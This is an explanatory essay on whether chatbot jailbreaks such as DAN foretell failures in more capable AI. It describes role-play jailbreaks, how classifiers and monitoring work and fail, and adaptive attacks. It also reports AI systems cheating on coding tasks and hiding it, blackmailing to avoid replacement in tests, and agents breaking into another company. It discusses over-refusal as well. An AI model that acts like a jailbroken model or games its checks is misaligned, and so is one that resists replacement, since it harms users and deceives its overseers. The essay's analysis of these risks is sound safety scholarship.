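# Chatbot jailbreaks as a warning about more capable AI

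## What a jailbreak is and what it gets past

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, opened to the public on 30 November 2022. It answers users' messages with a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue text. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes, and users began looking for ways around the refusals almost at once. According to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, within a month somebody had posted a long message on the forum Reddit, written in plain English, instructing the chatbot to play a character named DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules to obey. ChatGPT was much more likely to give harmful information while playing DAN.

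Sources disagree about who wrote the first version of DAN. Business Insider credits an electrical engineering student who posts as walkerspider, while Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits another Reddit user and dates the first guide to 15 December 2022. The student said that he meant DAN to be neutral rather than evil, and that the existing restrictions were also blocking things they probably shouldn't have. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) describes an early result in which ChatGPT answered twice when asked for the date and time. In its own voice, it said it could not give them. As DAN, it gave a date, a time to the minute and an assurance that it had access to any information it wanted. Vice reported that other users got slurs and conspiracy theories out of it, although OpenAI's content policy prohibited hateful and deceptive output.

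DAN was a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its developer tried to make it refuse. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, explained that the word comes from devices like the iPhone, whose owners got round its restrictions to add their own apps. By the time she wrote, in April 2023, a computer science student was running a website where visitors submitted jailbreaks and voted on them. In her main example, a mild one, ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, then explained it once it was playing a villain's confidant. OpenAI told her that it learned from people who pushed the limits of its models, and that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called public release a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system with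 permission to find its weaknesses. He also expected the stakes to rise a great deal over time.

### The path of a harmful request

In 2022 OpenAI relied mainly on training the model itself to prevent misuse, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted that December on Astral Codex Ten. Leading developers have since added considerably more protection. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model, from training to account bans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a rival model, describe these safeguards in some detail, though both companies sell the models they are describing.

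Suppose a user asks one of these services for working ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.

The model itself may decline a harmful request because of refusal training, in which the developer gives it harmful requests and adjusts it to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. Nobody can list every harmful request in advance, so the model has to generalise from examples, which it does imperfectly. It may answer a harmful request that looks unlike anything in its training data, and role-play was enough to get such answers in 2022. It may also refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about the best way to kill a mosquito, an example given by Science News Explores. Blocking harmless requests because safeguards are too broad is called over-refusal.

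A classifier may block a request even when the chatbot would have answered it. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen inputs or outputs for harmful content. When an input classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the service hands the request to a less capable model and notifies the user. But a classifier can't reliably identify who is asking. In a later post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic points out that much security work looks the same whether it is done by an attacker or by a professional the target has hired, and that only context separates the two. Requests for ransomware are easy to classify because hardly anybody has a good use for it, but a request to find flaws in a piece of software is hard because it could come from either. Developers therefore have to choose how many harmless requests to block in order to stop harmful ones.

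An output classifier reads the reply, which gives the service another chance to catch a disguised request, because working ransomware still looks like ransomware however oddly the user phrased the question. OpenAI checks messages in two steps. A fast classifier first determines whether the conversation touches on the domains OpenAI guards most closely, which are biology and chemistry, and computer security. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside the model as it generates text. A suspicious pattern pauses the reply until a further check clears or stops it.

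A reply that is harmless on its own gets past all of these safeguards most easily. OpenAI's list of threats for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps, spread over several sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful. Checks on single messages would not catch these users.

Companies try to address that gap by monitoring use after the fact. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability for 30 days, partly to look for malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff then assess them in context, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety*. Reviewing weeks of use can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. But by then the user already has the reply, and each company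 can review only its own traffic.

As a last measure, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. With Astra, it can also take the gentler step of making the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Neither measure takes back what the user has already learned, and a determined user can return through a stolen account or switch to another model. He might choose an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. If he runs it on his own machine, he has no account to close and faces no classifier unless he installs one, and he can train the model to stop refusing. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the safeguards of leading models, gave *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as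 Safe as Its Weakest Model".

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, or layered defences. It combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. It works only to the extent that the layers fail against different attacks. If one trick defeats both the refusals and the classifiers, two layers are little better than one. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

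### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. If a film club's chatbot has instructions never to give away an ending, a narrow jailbreak might be a phrasing that gets it to reveal the ending of one particular film. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. For the film club's chatbot, that could be a paragraph that makes it spoil any film when pasted in front of a question. DAN was closer to the universal kind, since people used much the same text to get all sorts of forbidden replies.

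The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer of safeguards. If that is right, a narrow jailbreak leaves the attacker stuck at the next step, while a universal one may help with the remaining steps. The assumption is plausible for laboratory work but less so for software, where one output can be dangerous by itself. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks accounts for this by allowing a high grade for a narrow or unreliable technique that turns up a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

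OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with current methods, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find them in every developer's models. Both companies aim to make the search long and expensive.

A jailbreak that gets past a refusal can also make the model's answer worse than it would have been if the model had answered without one. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If a chatbot responds to a harmful request with nonsense, its safeguards have still failed, but it hasn't helped anyone carry out the request.

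### Misuse and misalignment

Jailbreaks are primarily a problem of misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. A minor example would be a student who coaxes a tutoring program into writing an essay it should only have helped him plan. Misalignment, by contrast, is harmful behaviour that neither the model's user nor its developer asked for. For instance, an assistant asked to sort someone's holiday photographs might delete all the blurred ones.

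OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe harm, with separate protections. Checks on users' intentions help little when the user wants nothing bad, so OpenAI runs another monitor that checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for things the user did not authorise and can halt the work.

A jailbroken chatbot does what its user asked, so by these definitions it is not misaligned. But its developer put a lot of effort into training it not to comply, and that training failed. Much of the disagreement is over how much this failure reveals about models that might act badly without anyone urging them to.

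### Capability thresholds

The damage a jailbreak can do depends on what the model was refusing to provide. The useful measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with their other tools. Lock-picking instructions give almost none, because books and videos cover the subject. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would get the lowest possible grade because every scanner detects the flaw.

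A jailbreak becomes more useful to an attacker when the model improves faster than the alternatives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that it could give a malicious user capabilities he could not find anywhere else. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic predicted that adversaries who stood to gain, for instance from cyberattacks, would be motivated to get round the safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that the consequences of a jailbreak also depend on the model's access and the protections around it, as well as its abilities. A jailbroken chatbot with access to a company's records and software can do more harm than one that can only write text.

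Developers try to keep pace by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes the usual procedure in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers identify the risks, set the thresholds, test each model against them, and add safeguards when a model could enable serious harm without them. A model that reaches a threshold has the dangerous ability when its protections are off, but an ordinary user may not be able to get the model to use it.

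OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. In biology, High roughly means that the model can help a novice pursue a known pathogen, and Critical that it can help an expert pursue a new one. In June 2025 OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards because its models were approaching High in biology, and it has treated models as High there since July 2025. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

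The designation is OpenAI's own judgement. In its tests, experts supervised Astra but gave it no hints. The model took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, then 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, recorded previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases but no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so there is some doubt about how far the model exceeds the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, reserving its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and relying on safeguards to keep other users from accessing them.

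### The inference in dispute

Since the first weeks of ChatGPT, users have found prompts that make chatbots break their rules. Is that a good reason to expect developers to release far more capable systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI, here an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people), with safeguards that fail?

- Some people think it does, because the jailbreaks show that the leading companies cannot control what they build, and sooner or later they will build something where a single failure is a disaster.
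- Sceptics answer that a chatbot coaxed into rudeness or into repeating what is already on the web shows little about dangerous systems, which will differ both in what they can do and in how developers protect them.
- Several developers concede that no model will be proof against every jailbreak, but hold that layered defences can make the serious ones too costly for nearly all attackers.
- And some argue that protection has to come mostly from outside the model, since an attacker who meets a good safeguard in one place can take his request to a weaker model or to an open-weight one.

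## The case that easy jailbreaks are a warning

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander published an essay on Astral Codex Ten, suggesting in its title that it was perhaps a bad thing that the leading AI companies could not control their AIs. He began with a smaller failure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violent scenes. The researchers had to find and penalise 6,000 bad responses to halve the rate at which the model produced them, and a clever prompt could still make it write violence. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again, and that it might never reach zero.

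OpenAI didn't want journalists to get racist remarks out of ChatGPT, so it put a lot of work into training the model not to make them, but users got round the training anyway. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a post from the same month, collected successful jailbreaks from the first day. It argued that if a system has a capability, somebody will find a way to use it, and that no amount of adjusting the system's outputs will remove the capability.

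Alexander told his readers they could care about offensive chatbots as much or as little as they liked. He was bothered that very able people had used the best technique they knew and it hadn't worked. He would have minded less if they had been saving a better technique for the AIs of ten years later, which might be much smarter and run vital infrastructure. But he had talked to them, and they freely admitted they had none.

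He did expect, though, that OpenAI would solve its public relations problem by collecting the jailbreaks that users found and training the model against them. He thought chatbots might reach the usual level of computer security within a few months or years, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in and everybody else uses the product as intended. That would be good enough for the next few products, but not once a single failure could be disastrous or an AI was clever enough to behave well only while somebody was watching.

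### The argument in steps

Alexander wrote an essay rather than a proof, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Developers wanted to stop their chatbots from doing certain things.
2. They had the money and the motive to stop them.
3. They failed.
4. Developers will build more capable systems with similar methods.
5. Those systems will be able to do serious harm.
6. So serious harm becomes possible, unless something changes.

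The developers' goals, resources and results can be observed, although people can still argue about how hard OpenAI tried. OpenAI failed to prevent the behaviour altogether, but it may still have made it quite rare. Safeguards also varied by 2026, when FAR.AI's methodology paper, *AI Security Leaderboard*, described some as hardened and others as quick and cheap to break.

The claim about similar methods was a prediction in 2022 and has mostly come true. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that all the leading companies use the same basic techniques, chiefly refusal training, to build guardrails into their models. But these companies now also put classifiers and account monitoring around the model, so their methods are similar for the model but rather different for the whole service. Much of the later argument depends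 on whether the model or the whole service is what matters.

Developers themselves also predicted that jailbreaks could cause serious harm. When Anthropic launched its Claude 2 chatbot in 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that jailbreaks led to trivial results at the time. But he was "deeply concerned" that in two or three years models would be able to do very dangerous things in science, engineering and biology, "and then a jailbreak could be life or death", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO says jailbreaking AI systems could become a matter of "life and death"*. Amodei was promoting a chatbot he called boring, so warning about dangerous chatbots did not hurt his company. His timing was still good, since OpenAI began treating its models as High in biology about two years later, in July 2025.

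The conclusion is only that serious harm becomes possible. How likely it is depends on how many people want to cause such harm and how competent they are. The conclusion is also qualified by "unless something changes", so if a new defence succeeds, a defender of the argument can always call it the change. The argument is worth debating only if its proponents specify what sort of change would be enough. Alexander's essay gives little detail on this, but some later writers are more definite.

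### The misuse version and the control version

Alexander ran together two worries that are worth separating.

In the misuse version, somebody gets dangerous help from a model that should have refused. This was Amodei's worry. On this view, a jailbreak matters in proportion to how much it adds to what that person could already do.

In the control version of the argument, a jailbreak shows that a developer can't reliably determine what its own model will do. The developer spends months teaching the model not to do something, and the model does it anyway when a user rephrases the request. Alexander noticed that ChatGPT could explain very well what its makers wanted and why, and then do something else. This counts against the hope that a more intelligent model will behave better simply because it understands its instructions better.

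*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* states this version more fully. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence. The memo's central claim is that developers grow models through automated training rather than designing them, understand the results poorly, and can do little except patch faults as they appear. Jailbreaks are one item on its list of evidence. According to the memo, a few words are enough to jailbreak every AI to date. That claim is too strong, given FAR.AI's finding that some safeguards have become harder to break.

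But MIRI relies more on failures that need no jailbreak. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. A user of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet complained that it cheated on coding tasks, apologised when he caught it, then cheated again where it was harder to spot. In one study's artificial tests, models from every developer included sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaking information when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

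Evidence for one version can be useless for the other. Suppose a tester jailbreaks a model and gets an accurate answer to a question about nerve agents. That is bad news about misuse, but the model did what its user asked, so it is little evidence of whether the model would do something nobody asked for. A nonsensical answer would have reduced the worry about misuse without changing the worry about control. The coding model's cheating, by contrast, is a failure of control that would not help a terrorist.

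The same goes for defences. An output classifier that caught every dangerous answer would prevent misuse through that service, but the model behind it would still produce those answers as readily as before. Conversely, a developer could have perfect control over a model and choose to publish it with no refusals.

Anyone who cites jailbreaks as a sign that AIs will one day act against everyone's wishes still has to show that the weakness that lets a user steer a model past its training would also leave a more capable model with harmful tendencies of its own. Alexander argued separately that a smart enough AI could pretend to be good during training and misbehave afterwards. That may be right, but it doesn't depend on jailbreaks, and he said himself that the ChatGPT of 2022 was too dumb to do it.

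### Ten years of fooling image classifiers

Alexander noted that journalists had tricked earlier corporate chatbots too, but those chatbots were all early attempts. An older problem of the same kind is better evidence that developers will go on failing.

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. In the early 2010s researchers found that they could alter a picture very slightly and make the program label it wrongly, so that it labelled a cat as guacamole. They called such pictures adversarial examples. In a standard form of the problem, the attacker starts with a picture *x* that a classifier *f* labels correctly. The attacker succeeds by finding a change *d* that makes *f*(*x* + *d*) the wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 8/255 of its full range, or about 3 per cent.

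This set-up favours the defender, because what the attacker may do is strictly limited and everyone can agree on whether an attack has succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call it a "toy" problem and report that it nonetheless remains largely unsolved after a decade. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 defences from leading conferences and journals that later fell to adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. By 2025, AI agents could carry out some of these attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent broke 75 per cent of the defences when they were presented as tidy exercises, but only 13 per cent when it had to work from the messy original code.

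Jailbreaks look harder to prevent than attacks on image models in nearly every way. The attacker can write anything, at any length. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and that model makes mistakes. Programs could find the strongest image attacks automatically, which let defenders train against them. Rando and colleagues write that people still find better attacks on language models than programs do, so a defender can't simply generate the worst cases and train on those. Since the easier image problem is still unsolved after ten years, they see little reason to expect quick progress on jailbreaks.

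They also give the other side's replies. One quite good reply is that a chatbot's task sounds easier than an image classifier's, because a classifier has to be right about every picture, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They answer that an attacker can break a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own, so it is hard even to define what the chatbot must never say.

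The comparison is also weak because image researchers usually let the attacker see all of the classifier's inner workings, whereas someone attacking ChatGPT sees only its replies, and OpenAI can close their account. Nicholas Carlini, who helped write the position paper, has said that giving attackers full access may have made the image problem too difficult to solve, although he added that the language model problem may be harder still. The defender's advantages disappear with an open-weight model.

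Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to jailbreak than older ones. But they distinguish between how a model does against attacks in general (the average case) and how it does against the best attack anyone can find (the worst case). They think developers may have improved the average case but barely improved the worst case. The average case matters more for slurs, since fewer slurs is a better result, but the worst case matters more when someone wants help making a pathogen, because one successful jailbreak may be enough.

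### Attackers who adapt

Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a defence works and will adapt to it. People who defend language models have often tested against a fixed list of old jailbreaks instead, which can miss attacks designed to get around the new defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. One defence trains a model to ignore instructions that a third party has planted in the text it reads. The attack success rate against it rose from 2 per cent on the standard test to 96 per cent. Another defence, aimed at jailbreaks, let through every request in the test set. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.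 On a selected group of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious commercial reason to make defences look bad. It also included people from HackAPrompt, which had more of a commercial reason because it runs this kind of competition. Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and the position paper, so the two are not independent evidence. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could fail, deliberately leaving aside the resources an attack would need, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They attacked the defences one at a time, whereas a commercial service combines several, although they report getting past combined filters too. They still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated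 attackers.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicted earlier in 2025 that the old pattern probably wouldn't repeat, because attacking language models is slow and expensive and many researchers lack the resources. A team backed by three leading laboratories then broke 12 defences in one paper. Attacks may still be out of reach for many researchers, and if so, a defence that nobody has broken may just be one that nobody had the resources to test.

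In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), including the eminent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, take the comparison with computer security further. They argue that defenders can't win an arms race in which new attacks take much less effort than new defences, and that jailbreaking is currently such a race. They report that from September 2022 to July 2024, one short phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models.

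They trace this to a well-known programming problem. In older programming languages, attackers can sometimes get a computer to treat data they supplied as part of the program. Language models have a similar problem because the developer's instructions and the user's message reach them as one run of text. Programmers spent decades inventing protections against such attacks, and attackers kept getting around them. The solutions that worked were languages in which the error can't occur and mathematical proofs that a program is free of it.

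Williams-King and colleagues argue that developers need to design AI systems for safety from the start, because patching one jailbreak at a time will leave similar ones open. They acknowledge that this is expensive. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to get that rate down to 0.01, which is around 4 errors in the whole program instead of at least 6,000. Nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for a large language model.

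In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presented a formal argument that no finite system of safeguards can guarantee protection against attackers who adapt, as reported in CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. Even if he is right, the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean jailbreaks have to be easy, and he advised continued testing and updating, along with preparing to recover from failures.

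The history of computer security also gives some support to the opposing view. Nearly all software has errors, and people do their banking with it anyway. This history is good evidence that attackers will keep getting in, but much weaker evidence that the result will be a disaster, since that depends on what a successful attacker can do before anyone stops him.

### What should happen if the argument is right

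Everyone agrees that people jailbroke ChatGPT in 2022, so that fact can't settle much. The disagreement is about what comes next.

If the warning is sound, jailbreaks should keep appearing in new models even where companies have strong reasons to prevent them. A sceptic who attributes the early failures to low stakes should expect them to stop in biology and computer security, where the stakes are high. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a May 2026 article republished by The Star that guardrails would probably remain a challenge "for some time" and that determined people could get past them, sometimes without much effort. He also runs Gray Swan AI, which helps companies secure their AI systems. Anthropic replied that its protections have many layers and that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

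The misuse version also implies that a typical successful jailbreak should become more dangerous as models improve, while anyone who thinks jailbroken answers are mostly junk should expect little change. An early result favours the warning. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study of its own models, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models lost less of their performance when jailbroken.

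People who hold the control version should also expect models to keep doing things nobody asked for, even after classifiers have stopped most misuse. If that behaviour faded as models improved while jailbreaks continued, it would weaken the control version but not the misuse version.

The strongest evidence against the misuse version of the argument would be a very capable public model, built with ordinary methods, that well-funded attackers with detailed knowledge of its safeguards had failed to jailbreak after several years of trying. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't expect current methods to produce such a model.

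## The case that chatbot jailbreaks show little

Sceptics deny that we can learn much from the record of jailbreaks about the harm that more capable systems will do. They can accept nearly everything in that record, and their case doesn't depend on safeguards working or on users soon running out of ways round them. They have four main arguments, and a person can consistently accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

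### Marginal risk

If a jailbroken chatbot explains something that is in any library, the jailbreak has embarrassed the developer but probably harmed nobody. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their method assesses marginal risk, which is how much such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The same comparison works for jailbreaks, where it is largely a question of uplift, meaning how much the chatbot adds to what a person could already do.

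*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. For email scams, an analyst first specifies who the scammers are and what they are trying to do. She then works out how much scamming happens without the model, and how well spam filters and banks already cope with it. Next, she looks for evidence that the model makes things worse, and considers how hard it would be to defend against the extra scams. Finally, she states her assumptions and what she is unsure about. A screenshot of a chatbot writing a scam email helps her with little more than the first step.

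Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biosecurity, had not clearly assessed marginal risk. That leaves the risk unknown rather than low. Assessments of marginal risk don't always support the sceptic's case, either. Kapoor and another member of the team, Arvind Narayanan, both Princeton computer scientists, described two of its results in a separate essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). The marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws automatically, but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent.

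AI companies make this argument too. In April 2026, according to the news site SFist, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for these companies told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards. All three companies sell chatbots, so they have an interest in this being true. But experts without that interest also said an attack would take a lot of expertise.

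David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask, which the companies' reply doesn't cover. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Every fact in such an answer may be public, but someone using a textbook has to pick out the relevant facts and spot his own oversights, which are tasks people pay consultants to do. Still, these accounts don't measure uplift, because both men were already experts and neither was trying to carry out an attack.

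How serious a jailbreak seems can also depend on the baseline. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reports Anthropic's response that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the jailbreak had got Fable 5 to do. This is a reasonable reply about one jailbreak, but if every company compares its model only with others on the market, no company is accountable for the combined effect. Suppose five models come out in succession, and each makes an attacker 10 per cent more effective. No single release looks alarming, but by the end the attacker is 61 per cent more effective. Comparing each model with last year's chatbot would mostly hide this increase, which a comparison with web search would reveal.

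### Proportionate effort

Early chatbots could do little damage, so it made sense for developers to spend little on safeguards. If those safeguards were weak because so little was at stake, their failure is poor evidence of how developers will guard a dangerous model.

Anthropic came close to making this argument when it defended its record in the June statement. It said its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It said these tests showed the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. After the dispute, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

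These are a company's claims about its own product. But Anthropic also said that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, and that keeping customers' data for 30 days hurt its relationships with those customers. This suggests the company was willing to lose at least some goodwill from paying customers to make misuse harder.

But Scott Alexander says OpenAI wasn't holding back a better technique in 2022. If so, a bigger budget would mostly have paid for more use of the same one. Williams-King and colleagues blame both the method and the effort.

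A developer that acts in its own interest will spend on safeguards according to what it stands to lose, which may be far less than what everyone else stands to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, but point out that there is no legal tool to make them do so. FAR.AI's 2026 finding that protection is uneven across leading models also counts against the argument, because models with similar abilities should have similar protection if stakes alone determined effort.

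In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admit they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They were responding to incidents in which AI agents misbehaved without a jailbreak, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another AI company, Hugging Face. They argue that known measures would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI hadn't used them. If they are right, a leading developer failed to act in time even though the stakes were high and a remedy was available.

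### Safety is not a property of a model

The main example in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is phishing emails, which trick readers into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may mention only a close deadline and attached details, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model writing the email doesn't have access to. So the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to have it refuse all requests for emails.

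They see the same difficulty with biological weapons and propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it didn't help him. A model that never wrote anything false could still help a propagandist, who could ask it to summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context himself. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did.

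Narayanan and Kapoor call jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and worry about the misuse that would remain if somebody fixed them all. On their account, the number of jailbreaks is a poor guide to danger in either direction. A model that nobody can jailbreak may still help a criminal. A supposed jailbreak may also produce something useful, as the security researcher Katie Moussouris believes happened with Fable 5. She considers its disputed output standard defensive work, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*.

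This is a good objection to treating jailbreaks as the measure of danger, but it isn't very reassuring, because it implies that anyone who tests a model for misuse will find a way to misuse it, however well the developer has trained it.

The essay allows a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful no matter who asks or why, so developers should train models to refuse to generate them. The essay originally made the same exception for sexual images of people who hadn't consented. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether somebody consented, so it would have to refuse all sexual images of people. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and dropped the exception, but still thought that refusing to generate any nudes was a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write emails.

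That is a large concession, because if a blanket refusal is sometimes justified despite its drawbacks, a developer has to estimate how much harmless use it would block for each kind of request. Refusing to write working ransomware would block very little. Cullen O'Keefe makes a similar reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

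Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They view AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what they said about jobs but disagreed about safety. He argued that earlier technologies are a poor guide because AI has emergent risks that even its developers don't know about.

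Kapoor and Narayanan explain in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that they never relied on slow adoption to prevent misuse. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new tool, but an attacker can start using it at once. For misuse, they look at whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and at how well society can build resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence and say that it must become central. These sceptics take misuse seriously, but they don't think that perfecting a chatbot's refusals would prevent most of it.

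### Obedience

In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that jailbreaks don't show AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling it. A developer steers the model with training, a user then steers it with a prompt, and the model follows the user. The people who talked to DAN wanted a chatbot without rules and more or less got one, which doesn't suggest that the chatbot had aims of its own, let alone hostile ones.

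Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, thinks this is much too low. In a comment under Byrnes's post, Sam Marks singled out Pope and Belrose's claim about jailbreaks for criticism.

The claim depends heavily on who controls the model. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse, but some users got it to comply, so those users were in control rather than the developer. A very obedient model isn't reassuring if it will also obey a terrorist.

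Pope and Belrose's argument is stronger against the claim that jailbreaks reveal hostile aims. When a model complies with a request, the request is enough to explain what it did. But the transcript isn't evidence that the model lacks hostile aims, either. Evidence on that question has to come from cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which no user asked for.

Obedience also gets harder to interpret once a model does more than chat. An assistant that reads its owner's email will see text from strangers, some of whom may have planted instructions in it. If the assistant follows those instructions, it is still obeying someone, but not its developer or user.

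### How the arguments fare as models improve

The marginal-risk argument depends most on what models can do now. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the risk would change as models and society's defences changed. One of their examples of a low marginal risk was the automated search for software flaws. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, partly for its ability to find such flaws. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) wrote that existing models could already mount sophisticated cyberattacks, though he considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, where they think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

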